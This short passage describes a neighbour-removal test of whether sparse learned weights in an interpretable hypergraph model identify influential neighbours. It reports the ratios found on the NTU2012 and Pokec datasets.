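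Removing neighbours is a better test of whether uneven weights identify the neighbours that affect a prediction. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses a model with sparse learned weights and removes the neighbours with the largest weights. On the NTU2012 dataset, removing the top neighbour lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one. With ten neighbours removed, the ratio fell to 3.0, because most of the possible effect had occurred by then. The advantage over random removal was smaller on the social network Pokec.
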